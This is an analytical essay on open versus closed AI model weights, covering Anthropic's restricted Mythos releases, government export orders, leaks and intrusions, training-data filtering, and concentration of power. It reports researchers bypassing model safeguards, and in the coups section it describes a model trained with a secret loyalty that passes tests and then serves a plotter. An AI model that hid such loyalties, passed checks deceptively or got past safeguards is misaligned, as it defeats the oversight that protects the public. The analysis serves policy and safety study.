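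On 6 October Anthropic partly replaced its hand-picked list with a programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. Each level includes the company's most capable models, with fewer of the classifiers that would otherwise block security work. The programme can reach many more defenders, but it depends on Anthropic being able to tell genuine applicants from impostors.

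### What critics said about Mythos

Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". A company does benefit when people think its product is very powerful, but the discovery of old flaws in well-tested software is hard to dismiss as marketing. A few weeks later, OpenAI was also restricting its own most permissive hacking model.

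Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected less to Glasswing than to people who used Mythos as an argument against open weights. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, he pointed out that similar alarms had followed GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and passed. He accepted that hacking is a more concrete danger than the disinformation people feared then. He also thought open models might learn hacking skills fairly quickly, since much of the relevant code is public, even if they fall further behind closed models overall.

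Lambert's main argument was that weights alone don't give anyone a working Mythos. A user also needs software that lets the model act, and a lot of hardware. Assuming a model of this kind had 8 trillion weights, Lambert roughly estimated that it would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of about $10,000 a day. That would stop most individuals, but not a foreign government or a gang that expects a ransom of several million dollars. Both the hardware and the software have also been getting cheaper or easier to obtain.

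Lambert also wrote that it is "not a tenable equilibrium" for essential infrastructure around the world to depend on one private company for its security. That is a strong objection to making Glasswing permanent. Glasswing is easier to defend as a temporary arrangement, because the alternative in April was to give attackers and defenders the model on the same day. Lambert wanted researchers to measure how much organisations with private access could fix before a wider release.

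### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

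Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and a report of this had reached the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the conflicting accounts of how much this mattered. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyberweapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had revealed a handful of minor flaws that other public models could also find.

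Anthropic later tested this claim. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero, because an attacker without access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from another model.

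These results come from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its models back online. Yet the government soon lifted the order, and Anthropic says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The order may still have affected the safeguards. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

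Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. The order showed that a government can cut off hundreds of millions of people from a closed model within hours. No government could have cut off access to Kimi K3 that way once Moonshot had published its weights.

The order was also a crude form of access control. Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is a criminal, and the order cut off foreign defenders along with foreign attackers. Applied to Anthropic's own staff, it could have kept some researchers from repairing the safeguards that worried the government. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "cartoonish" because the same government favoured selling advanced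 AI chips to China. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) warned that foreign customers might conclude they should not depend on American AI at all.

Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, wrote that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually. He also noted that earlier attempts to control software exports had generally failed.

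The legal basis was uncertain as well. Rozenshtein explains that American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose such a control at once by writing to a single company, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. But users of a closed model send questions and get answers without ever receiving its weights, and export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the department does not count potential access to technology as a release, and that a model's future answers do not exist yet. A government would need clearer law to use withdrawal regularly.

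### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 organisations access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration approved customers case by case and hoped the delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

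This was a gentler measure than the one against Anthropic, because nobody lost a product they were already using. It also let outside experts keep looking for weaknesses in the safeguards before the public got the model. OpenAI had already run automated searches for ways past the safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip.

OpenAI accepted the limit only as a short-term step and objected that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. It described GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, as better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. If that is right, a long delay could have helped attackers by depriving defenders of a model more useful for defense than for attack. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the order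 against Anthropic, also warned in late June against restricting access to the most advanced American models.

By 10 July both companies had government approval for a wide release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). A delay of about two weeks gives testers time to find a serious fault in the safeguards, but it is too short for most defenders to change anything unless they are among the approved customers.

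### Insiders, intruders and stolen weights

Every restriction on a closed model depends on the owner controlling who can reach it, and Anthropic failed to do this with Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group had apparently not used the model for attacks, and Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

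David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose 2,000 people can use a restricted model, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 per cent. With 8,000 people, it is over 99.9 per cent. An owner that expands access to help more defenders should therefore expect leaks, and needs monitoring that finds them quickly.

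Lindner went further and said that if an online forum had breached Mythos, China must already have done so too. That doesn't follow, although the worry is reasonable. The forum's members used the model through an account, which Anthropic could close, and the reports do not suggest that they copied the weights.

Users also keep finding ways past the safeguards of closed models, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such techniques. It has started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious each new technique is. The scale would measure how much more an attacker could do with the technique than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could discover it. The technique behind the June order would have scored low on the first measure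 if Anthropic's tests were right.

Intruders are a separate problem. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through other companies' software in less than 12 hours, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post, says they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages.

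Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it had not exposed the weights, the source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The company said it had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and had blocked the agents the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the intrusion meant for national security. Each company has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral works in security and Anthropic depends on its customers' trust. The incident is evidence about the security of Anthropic's sales and personnel software, but it is little evidence of how well the company protects its weights, whose attackers may be foreign intelligence services with far more time and money than a start-up.

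A thief with the weights could run the model without classifiers, monitoring or bans, just as if the developer had published it. Fewer people would probably gain access, because a government that stole a valuable model would have reason to keep it secret. But the developer might not know about the theft, and so would not warn anyone.

The size of a model's weights gives the developer some protection against theft. If a company limited outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to 100 megabits a second, a thief would need about 35 hours to copy a model as large as Kimi K3, which gives monitoring staff a chance to notice. The limit would not slow an insider who can remove it or carry out a disk.

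### Can developers build safeguards into open models?

Because fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals, researchers have tried to produce open-weight models that never learn dangerous material. A model acquires most of its knowledge during its main period of training, from trillions of fragments of text. If the developer first removes documents about making biological weapons, the model will have little knowledge of the subject for a user to extract later. Teaching it the subject should also be much harder than getting it to discuss something it already knows.

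Filtering training data has had mixed results so far. Casper and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one of them, led by O'Brien, the filter needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, so computing power need not be an obstacle. But another team found that filtering did not work for gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how, which makes the difference hard to explain.

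Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. Its effects have been less lasting for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien's filter also removed many harmless documents, which could make a model worse at legitimate biology. If a filter misses too much, the developer may find out only at the end of a long, expensive training run and have to start again.

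Even perfect filtering of training data has limits. Models can sometimes infer facts that no single document contains, and researchers do not know how often a model gains a dangerous ability from a combination of harmless texts. A user can also give a model the documents that its developer filtered out and ask it to explain them. Filtering would then protect people only to the extent that the material is hard to find.

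Modular training aims to confine certain knowledge to a separate part of the network, so that a developer can leave that part out of the version it publishes. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned research on this by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but gave no results. If modular training works on large models, one training run could produce a full version for vetted researchers and a safer one for the public. Someone with enough data and computing power could still try to train the missing knowledge back in.

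Developers can also release a model in stages, offering it first as a closed service and publishing the weights later if nothing goes wrong. Casper and colleagues recommend this because it lets developers see unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. The developer still has to be willing to hold back the weights if problems appear. Moonshot released K3 in this order but published the weights despite the British and American test results, whereas Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

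Filtering and modular training are more promising for biology than for hacking. Most people who use an AI model never need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, so a developer can remove much of it and keep the product useful. Writing good software, however, requires knowledge of how software fails, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate knowledge used for attack from knowledge used for defence in computer security.

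## Is control by a few companies the greater danger?

Every safeguard on a closed model also gives its owner some say over what other people can do. A company that can refuse service to a hacker can also refuse it to a newspaper or a government department, and any change it makes to its model affects everyone who uses it. People who make the ownership claim think this power is a greater danger than the misuse it helps to prevent.

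### Dependence on a few owners

Yann LeCun argued that control by a few companies is the greater danger in a 2023 post addressed to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three AI researchers who had warned about the technology. He called their doomsday scenarios "preposterous" and said that such warnings helped corporate lobbyists. He expected that if governments regulated open AI, a handful of American and Chinese companies would take control of AI platforms. According to The Decoder, he wrote that this prospect "keeps me up at night" because of the great risk to democracy and cultural diversity.

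Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes the "godfather" accusing rival companies' leaders of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves. A $10 million safety licence, for example, would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it would stop a university or a small competitor. The large company could sincerely believe the licence is needed and still benefit from it.

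French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at a Paris trade fair in June 2026, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, and saw "a big arrogance" in the idea that only a few can control AI. At the same fair, he attacked the US government's order that had just cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He was therefore defending access to the closed products of a company he distrusts. He objects to any company or state having the power to cut people off.

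Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, calls this kind of dependence "digital feudalism". Medieval peasants worked a lord's land on the lord's terms. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he fears an economy in which small businesses and public agencies have to automate their work but "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". They could not inspect a closed model for hidden faults or freely adapt it to their own field, and they would have only the company's promise to keep their data private and continue the service. Konwinski fears that scientists, too, will be able to work at the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories.

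The comparison with feudalism is weaker while several companies sell similar models, because a customer who dislikes one company's terms can switch to another. It would be stronger if most of those companies failed, or if a government made them all adopt the same terms.

### How a small group could seize power

A more serious worry is that whoever controls the best AI could use it to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

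In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many helpers, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them could refuse or warn others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each helper has a 99 per cent chance of going along with the plot, independently of the others. If the plot needs 1,000 helpers, the chance that all of them go along is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 10 helpers, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. Real plots can survive some refusals, and people often join whichever side seems to be winning, but a plot with fewer helpers still gives fewer people the chance to stop it.

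Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways to do without the helpers. In one, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Each replacement might look like an ordinary way to save money, and the systems might follow the law until the leader ordered them to break it.

The head of an AI company could instead train a secret loyalty into a model. The model would behave normally and pass security tests, so the armed forces would install it in drones and other weapons. Once the model controlled enough of these weapons, it would carry out the plotter's instructions. If the company used the model to help build its successors, the loyalty could pass to later models with very few people knowing.

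The people running a leading AI project could also keep its best model to themselves. They might use a huge number of copies to plan strategy, hack rivals' computers, influence the public and design weapons, while everyone else had only weaker models. They could gain power this way until they were able to stage a coup.

These routes require AI that is better than people at most of the relevant work, and the first two also require a state that depends on it. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument is a forecast, like the argument about AI-made pandemics. But the harm could be very hard to undo, because a dictator with an army of machines would not have to fear a mutiny.

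This is the best reason to take the ownership claim seriously, but it supports a different version of the claim from LeCun's. Some of the most likely plotters are heads of state and generals, not companies. The proposed remedies are also much more limited than publishing weights. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid and prevent the use of their models for coups, check models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A parliament, a court and a few competing companies could check a president's power without criminal gangs also having the model.

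### Anthropic and the Department of War

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) showed how much the owner of a closed model and a state can each influence how the model is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

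American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department allowed many uses, including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

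Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons as well as moral ones. He argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to run lethal weapons reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. If so, "all lawful uses" would be a weak limit. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

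On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he said, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security systems, and cut it off from the department's partners. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act, which would have let it compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later observed that the department was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

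Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though it accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not treat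 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree.

The government's supporters have their own argument against corporate power. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology, or set conditions on its use, creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute says that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Nobody elected Amodei, and a private veto over an army is a form of concentrated control. But one of the uses he vetoed was state surveillance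 of its own citizens, which could concentrate power far more.

Anthropic's control was also weaker than the word "owner" suggests. The limits existed only in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That cleared Anthropic of posing a special danger, but it would not reassure Davidson and his co-authors, because any model whose workings nobody understands could have a secret loyalty.

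In another incident, a model owner's choices hindered a public agency even though the two had no dispute. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign of malice or negligence, but the agency still had to wait for the company to let it use the model for its own work.

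Competition would not necessarily have protected Americans from surveillance. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Suppose five companies can supply a suitable model and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing to help with some abuse. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so the government has about a 67 per cent chance of finding a willing supplier. With an equally good open-weight model, the government wouldn't need a supplier. Spreading a technology widely takes away a company's power to refuse a government, even when the company is right to refuse.

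### The open letter of July 2026

The argument over open weights intensified in July. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 had alarmed US officials, who were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft led the effort, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

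The letter's economic case is its strongest part. Microsoft and the other signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, which creates competition and lowers prices. The evidence supports this argument. Two studies cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) found that open-weight models cost 70 to 90 per cent less to use than closed models of equal ability. One of the two also found that the open models' share of an online marketplace changed with their price and quality, as would be expected if they were competing with closed models.

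The argument about customers' control is sound too. An organisation that runs its own copy can keep its data to itself and adapt the model. It can also keep using the model if the developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or has to withdraw its models, as Anthropic had to in June.

The signatories also argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. This is true, but it doesn't show that everyone should get the models at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws suggests that equal improvements on both sides can favor attackers at first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders a strong model without publishing it.

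Finally, the letter warns that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". If most hospitals rely on the same service, one breach or faulty update can affect them all. But an open-weight model can also become a single point of failure. Brooks counts more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. These versions have many makers, but they all started from Alibaba's weights, so a weakness in the original could survive in thousands of them. Having several independently trained models protects against this, whether or not their developers publish the weights.

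The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that a ban is the wrong response. They ask governments to expand access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions". They don't say which restrictions would be premature or what evidence would justify a restriction. That is the hardest question, since few people in the dispute were defending a total ban.

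### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later it published a reply in which Amodei said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good" and agreed with the letter about access, customers' control and, at least for some uses, competition. He also thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since the criminals who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

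Amodei disagrees with the letter about safety. The letter presents openness as a way to build better safeguards and strengthen defenders, but he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, because defences such as vaccines take so long to deliver. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, to settle the question with evidence.

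His first concern, ahead of misuse, is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or for severe repression of its own people. He says that whether anyone publishes the weights is irrelevant to that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. He therefore wants to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models on a large scale.

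So Amodei also fears concentrated power, but he expects the worst of it from dictatorships. This gives him a good answer to LeCun, because open weights would do little for citizens whose government has far more computers than they do. But his remedy would also concentrate power. If export controls work as he hopes, the strongest AI will belong to a few American companies and to a government that had recently tried to force one of them to drop its limits on surveillance. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against such abuses within democracies, and a month later he risked a large part of his business over one of those lines. But the measures he proposed in July, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, would not protect people from an American president or from Anthropic itself.

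### What each side stood to gain

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that principles explain much of the debate. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, so it gains customers when more organisations run their own models. Replit sells AI services but did not make its own models, so it wants cheap ones to build on, and its president welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices. OpenAI had just had to work closely with the government before it could release GPT-5.6 widely, so it had reason to discourage officials from deciding which models companies may offer.

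Anthropic had an interest on the other side because its business depends on people paying for Claude. Amodei admitted that a ban on open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks and others accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its closed models.

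Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* cites Mozilla's 2026 report, which found that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4 per cent of the money. If so, closed models do two thirds of the work for 96 per cent of the money, or roughly 12 times as much per unit of work. Some of the difference arises because organisations that run an open model on their own computers don't pay anyone for using it, and closed models may do harder jobs. Even so, a company that sells a closed model has a lot to lose if customers decide that an open one is good enough.

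Commercial interest doesn't predict everyone's position. OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's biggest closed-model competitors, abstained at first but then signed the letter, which warns about "a small number of closed models", while keeping their own best models closed. If a closed business model were enough to explain Anthropic's refusal, they should have refused too. These motives are a reason to check each company's factual claims, but an argument about vaccines or competition can be right regardless of who profits from it.

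### Do open weights spread power?

LeCun and Brooks assume that publishing weights moves power from a few companies to everyone else, and to some extent it does. Anyone who downloads a model can use it without permission, and competition limits what closed companies can charge. Investors may also expect open models to affect the economy differently from closed ones. Björkegren examined 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025 and found that the interest rate on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. One possible explanation is that investors expect different people to profit, but he warns that many other explanations are possible and that he has little data.

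People who download a model can use and adapt it, but they can't improve on it as its developer can, because progress in AI has required enormous amounts of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, some people, including its author, objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they assumed that AI would consist of clever algorithms, in which case anyone with the algorithm could have become a leading developer.

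Two organisations with the same model can have very unequal power. Suppose a company publishes its model's weights, and 1,000 universities can each run 10 copies, or 10,000 in total. If the company can run a million copies, it can do 100 times as much work with the model as all the universities combined. It may also have a newer model that it hasn't published. Open weights therefore offer limited protection against a group that keeps the best model for itself and has most of the computers. They help most when the open model is close to the frontier and many other organisations have the hardware to run it.

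That hardware is very unevenly distributed. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 5 to 6 per cent and America's at about 75 per cent. It adds that if Europe adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it would exchange one dependence for another. The new dependence would be milder in one respect, because Chinese developers cannot take back a model that Europeans have already downloaded. But Europeans would still rely on those developers for the next version, and would have to trust that the weights contained nothing harmful.

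Open weights also exist only because someone with a very expensive model decides to release it. LeCun has described how Meta's leaders argued every week about whether to publish Llama 2, until Mark Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." Many start-ups then built on the model. Brooks notes that by August 2025 Meta had delayed its largest open model and was suggesting that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models behind a paywall. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun complains that there is "no credible provider of open AI platforms from the West anymore". A movement meant to free people from a few companies therefore still depends on such companies' decisions to publish. Brooks concedes that frontier models need immense capital and that firms may share them only for a time.

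LeCun's solution is Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions would train a model together through federated learning. Each would train a copy on its own data and send the others only the resulting changes to the weights, not the data. Unlike publishing weights, this would spread the ability to make models as well as use them, if it worked at the frontier. But CFA Institute (2026) points out that it would still need secure cloud systems, reliable energy, continuing investment and someone trustworthy to coordinate the work. Even with pooled resources, the countries would need to match companies that already own most of the computers.

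### Harms that need no monopoly

The strong form of the ownership claim is that closed control is the *only* real danger. Even if thousands of equally powerful developers shared the market and none could dominate anyone, people on dark-web forums could still fine-tune an image model on photographs of a child. Hackers could still connect a cheap model to ARTEX, and an agent like Claude Mythos 5 could still attack a stranger while trying to finish its task. Some of these harms might be worse, because nobody could withdraw the models involved.

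Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sympathetic to open models, made a similar distinction in 2024. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, they called concentration of power "perhaps the biggest danger" and open models an antidote to it. They had found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones did, but they accepted that open image models were already riskier than closed ones, which their owners can repair. Their finding about language models is now less convincing, since open models contributed to the hacking surge of autumn 2026.

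LeCun answers such worries by comparing AI to the printing press, which the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist. He sees language models as another way to spread knowledge and calls blocking them medieval obscurantism. The comparison fits a chatbot that explains chemistry better than it fits an agent that hacks into a company, because the agent carries out the break-in itself instead of only giving people information, as a book does.

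He also points out that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those problems. This argument for resilience applies better to fraud than to pandemics. Anyone who calls the other dangers manageable also accepts that closed control is not the only danger. To show that it is the greater one, they need evidence about both.

### Reducing one danger can increase the other

Such evidence can't settle whether concentrated control or wide access is the greater danger today. The harms of wide access are better documented, but the worst misuse and the worst harms of concentration are both still forecasts. Someone deciding whether to publish a particular model needs to know how much that decision would change each danger, not which is greater overall.

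Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance of a small group permanently seizing power and a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack. If the two outcomes would be equally bad, concentration of power is the greater danger.

| | Chance of a seizure of power | Chance of a catastrophic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model published | 2% | 1% |
| Model A published | 1.9% | 1.5% |
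| Model B published | 1% | 1.1% |

Suppose model A is excellent at hacking, but few honest people have the hardware to run it. Publishing it lowers the chance of a seizure of power by 0.1 points and raises the chance of an attack by 0.5 points, so it does more harm than good unless a seizure of power would be more than five times as bad as an attack. Suppose model B is a good general assistant that thousands of institutions can use. Publishing it lowers the chance of a seizure of power by 1 point and raises the chance of an attack by only 0.1, so it is worthwhile unless an attack would be more than ten times as bad as a seizure of power. A person who fears concentration of power most could therefore reasonably oppose publishing A and support publishing B.

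Restrictions involve the same trade-off. A government that allowed only two companies to hold powerful models would have fewer leaks to worry about, but it would make those companies, or itself, much more dangerous.

Some measures reduce one danger without adding much to the other. An army can buy AI from several suppliers, auditors can search closed models for secret loyalties, and universities can get computing time without everybody getting the weights. Courts can also stop a government from ruining a company that refuses to help with surveillance, although two federal courts have so far ruled differently in the Anthropic case.

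## Should a release be judged by what the model can do or by who can use it?

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone knows how people will use them. Some developers set a limit on dangerous abilities in advance and check whether the model crosses it. Others estimate how much the release would add to what people can already do. Still others consider who might misuse the model and what each of them would gain. The three methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

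### Capability thresholds

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that twelve developers had published safety policies for their most capable models by April 2026. In these policies, developers commit to adding certain protections if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. A developer might release a model only to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, and might withhold it from the public if it crosses a higher one, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Nearly all the policies have thresholds for hacking and for weapons of mass destruction.

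Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known weapons, and whether a model could help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapon, and whether a model could help moderately resourced teams that include experts. Both thresholds are therefore already defined partly by who would use the model.

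In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop such weapons. It warned that it might soon be impossible to tell clearly whether a model had reached the next threshold. By September it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to that model's system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

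In testimony that Zhang quotes, the computer scientist David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. This is a practical worry, because the hacking framework ARTEX got more out of older models without changing their weights.

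The owner of a closed model can respond to unclear test results by assuming the worst and adding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, when tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A developer that wants to publish weights does not have this option, because users can remove the safeguards. It has to publish despite the doubt or hold the weights back.

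### Marginal risk, step by step

Even a model with dangerous abilities adds little danger if everyone can already get the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the danger a release adds. One of its examples is using open models to find software flaws automatically.

| Step | Their answer in early 2024 |
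|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit |
| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers already have good tools for finding flaws, and need only one flaw that works |
| 3. List the existing defences | Defenders run the same tools on their own software, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect systems in several layers |
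| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | There is no known case of malicious users doing this successfully with an open model |
| 5. Judge how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use AI models too, and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and the offence-defence balance will not change dramatically |

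They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps gave the opposite result for fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person and good defences were hard to find.

Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about software flaws was reasonable in 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences did. At least two of the answers have since changed. At step 4, researchers have used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, and criminals used open models in the attacks of autumn 2026, although mostly against known weaknesses. At step 6, a British official who tracks these attacks expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Estimates of marginal risk should therefore be dated, and a developer cannot take back released weights when an estimate goes out of date.

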